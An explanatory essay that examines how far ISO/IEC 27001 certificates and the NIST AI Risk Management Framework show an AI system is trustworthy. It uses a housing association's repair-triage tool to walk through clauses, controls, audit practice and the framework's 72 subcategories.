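# Whether ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework Give Real Assurance of Trustworthy AI

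## What assurance means, and what the two frameworks are for

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, which means protecting data against leaks, tampering and loss of access. An organisation that meets its requirements can obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence. It is voluntary, and nobody issues a certificate for it. Organisations that build or sell AI systems cite both documents as reasons to trust those systems.

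Suppose a housing association is buying a tool that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. The vendor sends an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a two-page statement that its AI governance is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". The association worries that the tool might rank a report of a gas smell as least urgent, that it might do so more often when the tenant writes poor English, and that the messages, which are full of addresses and health details, might leak. The certificate is relevant to the leak if it covers the part of the company that handles the messages, but it is not relevant to how the tool sorts them. The alignment statement touches on all three worries, but it is the vendor's account of its own conduct and may not contain any figures.

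### Three claims and two kinds of evidence

Assurance is justified confidence, resting on evidence, that a stated claim about a system or an organisation is true. So the claim has to come first, and it is easy to run several together. Take the vendor's testing for missed emergencies:

- *The organisation has a procedure.* A written rule says that every new version of the tool must go through a test on old repair requests.
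- *Staff followed the procedure.* The current version went through that test in March, and a named manager signed it off.
- *The system is trustworthy.* The current version rarely ranks an emergency as routine, and this stays true once tenants start using it.

A policy document is enough to support the claim that a procedure exists, but showing that staff followed it takes records such as logs, signed forms or minutes. Both are process evidence, which shows that someone carried out or recorded an activity. Outcome evidence, such as test results or incident rates, shows how the system behaves or what happened in use. A test report can contain both kinds, because its existence, date and signature are process evidence and the error rate it gives is outcome evidence. A buyer who sees only a register entry reading "testing complete" learns nothing about the error rate.

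Following a procedure is evidence that a system is trustworthy only if the procedure tends to produce systems that behave well. That premise can fail even when everyone is honest. The vendor might run its test, find that the tool ranks one emergency in twenty as routine, record the result, decide that the risk is acceptable and release the tool, all with its records in perfect order. The AI RMF contains no error rate at which the vendor should have stopped. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. Under the framework, organisations should follow any limits set by their sector or the law, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none.

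### Who stands behind the claim

In a self-declaration, the vendor describes itself. In a customer's audit, the buyer or someone it hires inspects the vendor, which takes money and leverage that a housing association may not have. In third-party certification, a body that is neither buyer nor seller inspects the vendor and issues a certificate stating that the vendor meets specified requirements.

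Accreditation, which is easy to confuse with certification, is the approval of a certification body by a national authority that checks the body's competence and independence. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) found that Finland's authority, the Finnish Accreditation Service, had approved six bodies to certify against ISO/IEC 27001 as of May 2025. The authority does not assess the vendor or its software. Bodies that no authority has approved can also issue certificates, which ISO leaves out of its annual survey, so a careful buyer also checks that the certification body is accredited.

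On these terms, the housing association's certificate is third-party process evidence about information security. An auditor has examined the vendor's documents, then its practice, and found that its information security management system (ISMS) meets the standard. A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews that an organisation uses to manage one kind of risk. The finding applies only to the part of the organisation within the certificate's scope. Özmen and colleagues note that the scope can range from a single local office to an entire corporation. A certificate for the vendor's head office might not cover the team that trains the tool.

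The alignment statement is a loose self-declaration. *Using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the technology site 7wData, warns buyers who ask for a statement of compliance with the AI RMF that the framework does not provide a way to determine compliance, because users choose the practices that suit their own risks. For anyone who needs a certificate, the guide recommends ISO/IEC 42001, a separate standard for AI management systems that accredited bodies certify.

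### Where the two documents come from

ISO/IEC 27001 began as a British document. In 1991 the UK's Department of Trade and Industry drew up criteria for evaluating the security of computer systems, along with a set of security practices. The British Standards Institution then published a set of security procedures as BS 7799 and split it into two parts in 1998. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) made the first part, a catalogue of practices, an international standard in 2000, now numbered ISO/IEC 27002. They adopted the second part, on the management system, as ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005 and revised it in 2013 and 2022. The security series built on ISO's successful management system standards for quality and the environment. The split still matters to buyers because organisations obtain certificates for the management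 system, not the catalogue of practices.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a US statute, directed NIST to write the AI RMF. The agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released the framework on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. NIST meant the framework for organisations of any size in any sector, whether they design AI systems or only use them. It added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

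NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework. In a notice above the *Executive Summary* (NIST, 2023), the agency cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order does not change the statutory definition of AI or require anyone to rewrite older documents, according to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026). NIST has renamed its topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

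### What "trustworthy" means

*Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary separate from ISO/IEC 27001, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiable here includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. Under this definition, a tool that sorts every request correctly is not yet trustworthy if nobody can check its record. The term also means little until someone has named the stakeholders and what they expect. Tenants expect a fast response to a gas leak, while the association's finance director may mostly expect fewer wasted call-outs.

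A note to the definition extends the term to organisations as well as to products, services and data. That breadth is sensible in a vocabulary, but it can mislead buyers in sales material, where evidence that a company is trustworthy can pass for evidence that its tool is, or the reverse. Another note gives fifteen examples of characteristics, including accuracy, safety, reliability, privacy and security. Information security covers perhaps a third of them on a generous count.

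NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and borrows several of its definitions from TS 5723. The table paraphrases the descriptions in the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) and applies each one to the repairs tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Outcome evidence a buyer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the needs of its intended use, accurately and without failure over time, including on data unlike its training data | Share of emergencies ranked as routine, on real requests |
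| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Results on messages about gas, fire and flooding |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised access and use, and withstands or recovers from attacks and unexpected events | Results of attempted break-ins; recovery time after an outage |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Share of complaints that staff could trace to a specific decision |
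| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means in context | How well staff spot wrong rankings with the tool's explanations in front of them |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data | Results of attempts to extract tenants' details |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers look for and manage systemic, statistical and human bias | Error rates by language, age and disability |

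An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is relevant to the security row and part of the privacy row, but it matches even these only loosely. NIST's examples of security concerns include data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has crafted to make the system err). Whether a vendor's ISMS deals with either depends on which risks the vendor chose to assess.

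NIST considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so a vendor cannot rely on its best results among the seven. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, and cautions that addressing the characteristics one at a time "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", since improving one can weaken another. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST calls a system that is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate undesirable, and this is the combination that should worry the housing association.

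NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds, such as how accurate a system must be, to human judgement. It concedes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and this problem remains. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* that governance frameworks typically lack a common set of working metrics for the different kinds of AI system, while researchers who build benchmarks produce detailed metrics but seldom connect them to governance evidence. A vendor can therefore have thorough governance evidence but few benchmark results, or the reverse.

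NIST acknowledged in the framework's one-page chapter on effectiveness that it had yet to evaluate whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and left that to future work. The chapter also lists nine benefits that users can expect, including better processes, clearer policies, a stronger risk culture and more capacity for testing. All nine are changes in the organisation, though they may well lead to better systems.

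### Why neither is a checklist, and how both become one

NIST wrote that the actions in the core of its AI Risk Management Framework "do not constitute a checklist". It says the same of the Playbook, a companion collection of suggested actions from which organisations may use as many or as few as apply to them. This flexibility makes sense because a bank's credit model and a museum's chatbot carry different risks, and a fixed list would be excessive for the chatbot or too thin for the credit model. ISO/IEC 27001 similarly has each organisation select its security measures after assessing its own risks, so two certified companies can have quite different measures.

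People who have to apply these frameworks need a checklist, though, and the AI RMF's 72 numbered statements fit easily into a spreadsheet. ToolJunction's *NIST AI RMF Implementation Checklist for Engineering Teams* opens by admitting that the framework was never meant to work as a compliance checklist, then offers one because engineers need something they can maintain. DSE's *NIST AI RMF Checklist Generator* lets a user track progress in the browser and export the result as a file. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, scores his own set of AI controls (measures meant to reduce a risk) against all 72 statements and counts 47 as met directly and 25 in part. He drafted the mapping with AI assistance on 9 November and reviewed it the next day. The mapping may be good, but it matches one document to another, and an organisation could copy it into a statement of alignment before building any AI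 system.

These three small examples do not show how common the practice is. Checklists are useful because they stop people forgetting steps, but a problem arises when a ticked item reaches a buyer who cannot see what the team did to justify it.

For ISO/IEC 27001, the tick means that the supplier has the certificate. Customers may ask their suppliers for one. Özmen and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that certification takes six to eighteen months and costs more than €50,000. That time and expense are part of what makes the certificate a credible signal that a company takes security seriously. They checked the websites of 97 information and communication technology firms in Finland and found 35 with the certificate. Those firms often advertised it in annual reports and press releases, where trust and reputation were recurring themes. The housing association's procurement form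 probably records only a yes and leaves out the certificate's scope, which the association would need to know what the certificate means.

Five kinds of evidence can help show how much assurance that yes provides. Close readings of the two documents can show whether an organisation could satisfy them with a bad system. Incident rates can show whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches, but not, on their own, whether certification is the reason. Studies of auditors and the organisations they audit can show how far the records match daily work. Individual cases prove that incidents happen at certified organisations, but not how often. Direct tests show how an AI system behaved under the test conditions.

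## What ISO/IEC 27001 requires and how a certificate is issued

ISO/IEC 27001 is a short document. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2023), which adopts it without changes, has ten pages of main text and an eight-page annex of 93 security controls. An organisation that claims to conform must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, but it may leave out annex controls if it gives reasons. According to the introduction, people inside and outside an organisation can use the standard to assess whether the organisation can meet "the organization's own information security requirements". Those include a customer's requirements only if the organisation decides to adopt them.

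The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 dates from October 2022. The responsible committee agreed in 2021 to study a full rewrite, but JIPDEC's December 2025 status report, *ISO/IEC 27000 ファミリー規格について*, listed no revision under way. A new edition of the overview standard, ISO/IEC 27000, came out on 3 July 2026, according to the certification body DQS. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* explains that organisations certified to the 2013 edition had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so any accredited certificate for the 2013 edition that a vendor still shows is no longer valid.

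### Clauses 4 to 10

Clause 4, on the organisation's circumstances, requires the repairs-tool vendor to work out which issues affect its information security, who has a stake in it, and which of those parties' requirements it will address. Since February 2024 the vendor must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Amendment No. 1 to IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2024) consists of that requirement and a one-line note, both of which ISO added to all its management system standards. It is the only amendment to the 2022 edition.

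Clause 4 requires only one record, the scope (4.3). The vendor sets the scope itself, after considering the issues and requirements it has identified and where its work depends on other organisations. If it excludes the team that trains the model, it must still consider the old repair requests that pass from the live service to that team every week, but the certificate does not cover the team's laptops.

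A buyer also needs to check which company holds the certificate. In a German forerunner of the Finnish study, Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind (2021) found that 2,664 of more than 900,000 firms mentioned the standard on their websites. Often they mentioned it because a partner, rather than the firm itself, had a certificate.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for setting a security policy, providing resources and assigning roles. The vendor must document the policy and make it available to interested parties "as appropriate".

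Clause 6 contains the most important requirements. Under 6.1.2, the vendor must define and apply a method for assessing risks. It sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept, then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information within the scope and names an owner for each. It estimates each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, uses them to determine a risk level, and compares that level with its criteria. Repeated assessments must give consistent, valid and comparable results, but the standard prescribes no scale for rating risk and no upper limit on the risk a vendor may accept. The vendor must keep a record of the method.

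The vendor only has to look for risks to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A leaked repair request is a loss of confidentiality, but a gas leak that the tool ranks as routine does not clearly fit under any of the three. A risk manager could argue that a wrong ranking is inaccurate information and list it under integrity, but the clause does not require the vendor to interpret integrity that way.

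Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, which is what the vendor does about each risk. ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard for bodies that certify information security management systems, lists the options (ISO, 2024). An organisation can avoid a risk by dropping the activity that creates it, remove the risk's source, change its likelihood or consequences, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it "by informed choice". Accepting a risk and doing nothing more about it can therefore be a valid treatment.

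If the vendor decides to act on a risk, it determines which controls it needs, from any source, and checks them against the annex to make sure it has not missed any. It then writes a Statement of Applicability and a treatment plan. Each risk's owner must approve the plan and accept the residual risk (the risk left after treatment). The rest of clause 6 covers planned changes and security objectives. The objectives have to be measurable only "if practicable".

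Clause 7 covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and the handling of documents. The vendor must keep evidence that its staff are competent, such as training records. Staff must also be aware of the security policy, but the clause does not require a record of this, so an auditor has to check by asking them.

Clause 8 requires the vendor to put its plans into practice. The vendor must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or made, carry out the treatment plan, and keep records of the results of both. A new version of the model might be a significant change, but the standard does not define the term. The vendor must also control any outside products and services that are relevant to its ISMS, and keep enough documentation to give confidence that its processes ran as planned.

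Clause 9 is about checking. The vendor decides what to monitor and measure, how and when (9.1), and must use the results to evaluate its security performance and the effectiveness of its ISMS. It can measure outcomes, such as the number of successful break-ins or the hours it takes to close a known vulnerability. It could also measure the percentage of staff who finished a training video, which is much easier to improve.

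The internal audit (9.2) must show whether the ISMS meets the standard and the vendor's own rules, and whether staff put it into practice effectively. The vendor plans the frequency and methods of its audits, taking into account the importance of each process and earlier findings. It must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial. This is difficult in a company of thirty people, where whoever understands the access system probably also runs it, and many small firms would do better to bring in an outsider. The vendor keeps records of the audit programme and the results, and must report the results to the relevant managers.

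In the management review (9.3), top managers assess the ISMS as a whole. The standard requires them to consider, among other things, unfinished actions from the last review, trends in audit results and measurements, feedback from interested parties, and the state of the treatment plan. They must then decide on improvements and changes, and record those decisions. Minutes that read "all items noted" would be a poor record because they contain no decision. Even good minutes show only that managers received the figures and decided something.

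Clause 10 requires the vendor to improve continually and to respond to any nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The vendor must correct the failure, deal with its consequences, look for its cause and for similar cases, and later check whether the correction worked. It must also keep a record of the problem, the action and the result.

### The 93 controls and the Statement of Applicability

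The annex of controls, Annex A, sorts them into four groups. The 2013 edition had 114 controls in 14 groups.

| Group | Controls | What they cover | Example for the repairs-tool vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Policies, inventories, access rights, suppliers, incidents, legal duties | Reviewing changes in the cloud provider's service (5.22) |
| People | 8 | Background checks, contracts, training, remote working | A channel for staff to report a suspected leak (6.8) |
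| Physical | 14 | Buildings, equipment, cabling, disposal | Wiping old laptops before resale (7.14) |
| Technological | 34 | Authentication, logging, backups, encryption, secure development | Restricting who can open tenants' messages (8.3) |

Most controls are one sentence long. Control 8.4, for instance, requires an organisation to manage access to source code "appropriately", and 8.29 requires security testing during development but does not specify what result the tests must produce. ISO/IEC 27002 gives more detailed guidance.

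According to ISO27001security, an information site about the standards, certified organisations must use Annex A to check that their system is complete, but they may choose controls other than those it lists or treat their risks in other ways. They record their choices in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, gives the reasons for including them, states whether each is in place, and justifies every exclusion from Annex A.

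Many exclusions are harmless. A vendor that writes all its own software can exclude the control on outsourced development (8.30), and one whose staff all work from home may have no office to secure. Other exclusions are more questionable. Suppose a vendor excludes the separation of development, test and production environments (8.31) because "the team is small". That is formally a justification, but whether it is a good one depends on the risk assessment, because the vendor may not omit a control that its chosen risk treatment needs. If the assessment never considered that an engineer might test on live data, the exclusion will look consistent with it.

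The Statement can also list a control as necessary but not yet in place. In a guide, Australia's employment department, DEWR, tells organisations to give an expected date for each selected control, and describes the Statement as the certification auditor's main guide. The Statement would be just as useful to the housing association, but the policy is the only document the standard requires the vendor to make available to interested parties. The association may therefore have to ask for the Statement or require it in the contract.

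### One risk, from register to record

Suppose the vendor keeps 200,000 old repair requests to train its tool. Its risk register, the list of risks it has identified, includes the entry "an unauthorised person downloads the training set" and names the head of data as the risk's owner. The vendor scores consequences and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It gives this risk 5 for consequences and 3 for likelihood, so the level is 15. Its criteria allow it to accept risks with a level of up to 8.

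The head of data decides to reduce the likelihood by restricting access (8.3), reviewing access rights every quarter (5.18) and logging downloads (8.15). The vendor compares this list with Annex A and adds another control, deleting data it no longer needs (8.10). All four go into the Statement of Applicability. The treatment plan lists who will do the work, the deadline and the budget. The vendor expects the likelihood to fall to 1, which gives a residual risk level of 5, and the head of data signs to accept it.

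Six months later, the internal auditor compares the access list with the list of current staff and finds that two contractors who left in the spring still have access, which is a nonconformity. The vendor closes their accounts and searches the download logs for signs of misuse. It traces the cause to a leavers' form that never reached the data team, then checks whether other systems have the same gap. At the next management review, managers consider the finding and decide to automate the form.

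The vendor now has a register entry, a signature, a plan, access reviews, an audit finding and a set of minutes, and nearly all of this is process evidence. The exceptions are the two open accounts and whatever the logs show about downloads, which are facts about how the control worked. The vendor needs such facts to check whether the estimated fall in likelihood from 3 to 1 was right. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

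If the vendor in the example had set its acceptance level at 15, it could have retained the risk with a signature from the head of data and no new controls. Data protection law would still apply, and an auditor could ask how the vendor meets it. But the auditor would have no grounds to object based on the risk scores alone.

### From first audit to certificate

Two standards govern the certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for information security. The current 27006-1 dates from March 2024, and UKAS, the UK's accreditation authority, required the bodies it accredits to switch to it by 31 July 2025 (*Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, 2024). The 2015 edition of 17021-1 reached the end of a periodic review on 5 March 2026, according to ISS's Serbian catalogue entry (*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, 2015).

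Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. According to PSQCA, Pakistan's standards authority, the auditor confirms the scope, checks whether the vendor has arranged its internal audits and management reviews, judges whether the vendor is ready, and plans the second stage. A vendor that has only just written its policies will have trouble at this stage, because the auditor also expects internal audit reports and review records.

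According to LRQA's *Assessment process*, a certification body's guide for clients, Stage 2 aims to confirm that the client has put its policies and procedures into effect, manages its processes effectively, has a planned approach to improvement, and meets the standard. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work, and traces records back to their source.

Auditors can check only a sample, so they can miss problems. Suppose sixty people have left the vendor and three of them still have working accounts. An auditor who checks ten leavers at random has a 57 per cent chance of picking none of the three. An auditor who picks the leavers with the most sensitive access may do better, so the auditor's judgement matters as much as the sample's size.

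The auditor reports any nonconformities as major or minor. A major nonconformity, such as a year without any internal audit, casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended. A minor one might be a single late access review. The vendor draws up corrective actions, and LRQA notes that clients must have time to correct a major nonconformity before the next assessment. The auditor then makes a recommendation, and the certification body decides whether to issue the certificate.

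A certificate typically lasts three years. Italy's accreditation body, Accredia (2011), describes the audit cycle in slides that quote the 2011 edition of the general rules, with one surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. Özmen and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle. Between audits, the housing association depends on the vendor's own checks, even though the tool's model may change every month.

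The length of an audit depends largely on how many people work for the organisation. *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, by the security consultancy usd, notes that this includes freelancers. Where several people do identical work, the certification body can count fewer of them, depending on how risky the work is. It may reduce their number to no less than its square root, rounded up, according to an answer on audit time from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies.

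Suppose the vendor has thirty people, of whom sixteen do nothing but label old repair requests. The certification body can count those sixteen as four, the square root of sixteen. Adding the other fourteen gives an effective headcount of eighteen, which the certification body uses to work out the audit time. It could use a higher figure if it thought the labellers' work was risky, and it probably should, because they read tenants' health details all day.

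Auditors can do much of the audit remotely. According to the US body ANSI, the 2024 rules no longer require an accreditation body's approval when remote work exceeds 30 per cent of the planned on-site time. Instead, the audit report must describe how far the auditors relied on remote methods and how well these worked.

### What the auditor does not do

The vendor, not the auditor, sets the acceptable level of risk. It chooses its criteria under clause 6.1.2, and its risk owners accept the risk that remains after treatment. An auditor can object if the vendor ignored its own criteria, applied them inconsistently or overlooked a law, but the standard contains no figure the auditor could use to show that the accepted level is too high.

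The auditor also does not try to break into the system. The stage 2 aims that LRQA lists all concern the management system and how the client runs it. An auditor may ask an administrator to open the access settings on screen, but trying to break in is a penetration test, which vendors usually buy separately. If the vendor has commissioned one, the auditor can check the report and ask what the vendor did about the findings. Control 8.34 requires anyone who tests a live system as part of an audit to agree the test with management first.

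The auditor does not test the model's outputs, so the vendor could pass every audit without anyone checking how the tool responds to a message like "I can smell gas." No clause or control in the Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions AI or how accurate software should be.

### Controls that still matter for AI

Some of the controls are appropriate protection against certain risks to AI systems. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Restricting access to information (8.3) can protect the weights and the training data. It also makes data poisoning harder, because fewer people can alter the examples the model learns from. The rules on source code (8.4) also cover development tools and software libraries, which an attacker could use to tamper with a model before its release.

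All this depends on the inventory of assets (5.9). The standard does not mention model weights, so the vendor has to recognise them as an asset and give them an owner. If a company lists its laptops and databases but not the model files it keeps in a shared folder, an auditor without AI experience might miss the omission.

Supplier controls (5.19 to 5.23) matter because many vendors build on another company's model or rent its computers. Vendors must agree security requirements with each supplier and monitor changes to its service. Control 5.22 gives the vendor a reason to notice if the supplier replaces the underlying model. The vendor might then check where the new model stores tenants' messages without checking whether it still recognises reports of a gas leak.

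Configuration management (8.9) requires the vendor to document and monitor its settings, which for this tool could include the score above which it treats a request as an emergency. An undocumented change to that score could do as much harm as a break-in. Separate environments (8.31) keep an experimental model away from live requests, and change management (8.32) requires a procedure for replacing a model. These controls make it more likely that the vendor is running the model it meant to release, but they provide no evidence that the model performs well.

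### ISO/IEC 42001, the AI counterpart

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, was published in December 2023. Its main addition is an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The missed gas leak and the tenant who writes poor English would both belong in that assessment, while under ISO/IEC 27001 the vendor can leave them out. NIST's table matching the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 also lists controls for the whole life of an AI system, from requirements and design through verification and validation to monitoring and event logs, and for the quality, origin and preparation of data. Validation is the most useful of these to the housing association because it should produce test results that a buyer can ask to see.

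ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001. The University of Oslo's *Summary of ISO/IEC 27001 ISMS Requirements* explains that ISO uses this structure for all its management system standards. An AI management system therefore also needs a scope, a policy, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews, and the organisation again decides how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, much as ISO/IEC 27006-1 does for information security. A vendor can run one combined system and hold both certificates, but the two scopes may differ, so the housing association would need to check that both include its repairs tool.

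## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

The AI RMF covers much that ISO/IEC 27001 leaves out, including whether an AI system works, whom it could harm and whether it treats people fairly. Its main part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which are split into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of something that should be true of the organisation or its AI system.

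### How the four functions fit together

Govern (6 categories, 19 subcategories) applies to the whole organisation and covers policies, roles, training, workplace culture, feedback from outsiders, and suppliers. For example, the repairs-tool vendor would keep an inventory of its AI systems (Govern 1.6) and have a plan in case another company's model fails (Govern 6.2).

Map (5 categories, 18 subcategories) covers one system and its setting. The vendor records what the tool is for, who uses it, which laws apply, which parts come from other companies, and how likely and how serious each possible harm is. This record includes the risk of a missed gas leak and tenants who write poor English.

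In Measure (4 categories, 22 subcategories), the vendor chooses metrics, tests the tool, tracks its risks over time and checks whether the tests are sound. NIST calls this kind of work test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In Manage (4 categories, 13 subcategories), the vendor decides whether to go ahead with the tool, ranks the risks, responds to them and monitors the tool after release.

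NIST allows organisations to perform the functions in any order, but expects most to start with Map after setting up Govern. By the end of Map, the vendor should know enough for an "initial go/no-go decision". If it goes ahead, it uses the mapped risks to choose what to test in Measure, and the test results to help decide which risks to treat first in Manage. It then uses complaints and errors from daily use to update its metrics and list of risks. The policies from Govern apply throughout.

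The weak point in this sequence is the list of risks. The phrase "as identified in the map function" appears in eight of the thirteen subcategories on evaluating the system, including those on safety, security, privacy and fairness. If nobody at the vendor thought of tenants who write poor English, the vendor can evaluate fairness only by age and disability and still satisfy the wording. Measure 3.1 covers unanticipated risks, but it relies partly on how the system performs in use, so a tenant may discover the problem first.

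### The subcategories that matter most for assurance

Map 1.5 states that risk tolerances are "determined and documented". The vendor can meet this with one sentence, such as a statement that the tool may rank no more than one emergency in 500 as routine. Under Measure 2.6, the vendor then demonstrates that the tool is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which in this case is one in 500. If the vendor had written "low" instead, it could argue that almost any result was within its tolerance. It could also have met Map 1.5 with a much looser limit, such as one in twenty.

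Under Measure 1.1, the vendor selects metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured". For example, the vendor might have only forty old messages from tenants who write in Polish, too few for a useful error rate. A list of such gaps is one of the most valuable documents a buyer could ask for, because a vendor has little reason to advertise it, but documenting the gaps doesn't reduce the risks.

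Measure 1.3 calls for assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague from another team is enough. It also calls for the vendor to consult outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a vendor that tolerates more risk can consult fewer people.

Measures 2.3 and 2.5 cover performance. The vendor measures how well the tool performs in "conditions similar to deployment", shows that it is "valid and reliable", and documents how far the results hold outside the conditions in which it developed the tool. Tidy messages made up by the vendor's own staff would be a poor match for what tenants type at midnight about a leaking ceiling. However, the measurement can be qualitative, and neither subcategory sets a minimum number of test cases.

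The number of emergencies tested matters. Suppose the vendor tests the tool on 300 real emergencies, chosen at random, and it catches all of them. At the 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a miss rate of about 1 per cent, five times the vendor's tolerance of one in 500. The vendor would need roughly 1,500 emergencies without a miss to support its claim. NIST recommends in its introduction to Measure that performance assessments include measures of uncertainty, but none of the 72 subcategories mentions this.

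Measure 2.7 states that security and resilience are "evaluated and documented". For the repairs tool, the evaluation should cover attacks on the model as well as on the servers. For example, a tenant might discover that adding the word "gas" to a message about a dripping tap moves it to the top of the queue. One evaluation before release is unlikely to be enough. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

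Under Measure 2.11, the vendor evaluates fairness and bias and "results are documented", but the results do not have to be good. If the tool misses twice as many emergencies in messages written in poor English, a vendor that records this has met the subcategory. The vendor also has to decide what fairness means. It could compare the share of emergencies the tool misses in each group or the share of all requests it marks as urgent, and the same tool can be fair by one comparison and unfair by the other. NIST acknowledges that standards of fairness are hard to define and differ between cultures and applications.

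Measure 2.13 covers the "effectiveness of the employed TEVV metrics and processes", meaning whether the tests work. The vendor's test probably relies on old requests that housing staff labelled as urgent or routine. If staff mislabelled some emergencies as routine, the test will count the tool as correct when it makes the same mistake. The vendor could check a sample of the labels against what the engineers found when they visited.

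Under Manage 1.1, someone determines whether the tool achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". This decision should draw on the test results, but the subcategory does not specify which results would rule out proceeding.

For the period after release, Manage 4.1 states that "monitoring plans are implemented", including ways for users to give feedback, appeal and override the system, along with incident response and change management. This will matter to the housing association for years because both the tool and the messages it receives will change. Practice in this area is still immature. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists areas for future work, including monitoring, evidence collection, and the division of responsibilities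 between developers, deployers and users.

### Documents, activities and results

How many of the 72 subcategories would produce evidence about the system? The sorting below is the author's own, not NIST's. It puts each subcategory under the least evidence that would satisfy every part of its wording:

- *Document:* it is enough to write something down, make a plan or a decision, or have a policy or process in place.
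- *Activity:* people also have to do something, such as train staff, consult users, examine a risk, monitor the system or follow a procedure, but they do not have to report how well the system performs.
- *Result:* someone has to measure, evaluate, validate or demonstrate how the system itself performs.

| Function | Subcategories | Document | Activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 14 (all others) | 5 (1.1, 2.2, 2.3, 3.1, 4.2) | 0 |
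| Map | 18 | 11 (all others) | 7 (1.2, 1.6, 3.1, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 4.1) | 0 |
| Measure | 22 | 5 (1.1, 2.1, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3) | 9 (1.2, 1.3, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 2.10, 2.12, 2.13, 4.1) | 8 (2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 2.11, 4.2, 4.3) |
| Manage | 13 | 5 (1.1 to 1.4, 2.1) | 8 (2.2 to 2.4, 3.1, 3.2, 4.1 to 4.3) | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 35 | 29 | 8 |

Process evidence alone can satisfy 64 of the 72 subcategories. The other eight, all in Measure, require a result, but only three clearly require a good one: 2.5 (the system is valid and reliable), 2.6 (it is safe) and 2.9 (the vendor validates the model). Measure 2.9 is included because NIST defines validation as confirmation that the system meets the requirements for its intended use. Measure 2.3 could be read as requiring a good result too. In each case the vendor decides what counts as good enough.

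Other readers would classify some of these items differently. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring the system's behaviour in use, and it counts as an activity here because a dashboard would satisfy the wording even if nobody drew conclusions from it. Manage 1.1 counts as a document because a signed decision is enough. Measure 2.8 and 2.10 call on the vendor to "examine" risks to transparency and privacy, which it could do without testing the system, whereas it has to "evaluate" security and fairness. Counting all four as results would bring the total number of results to twelve, or one in six. Documents and activities are even harder to tell apart, but that distinction matters less because both are process evidence.

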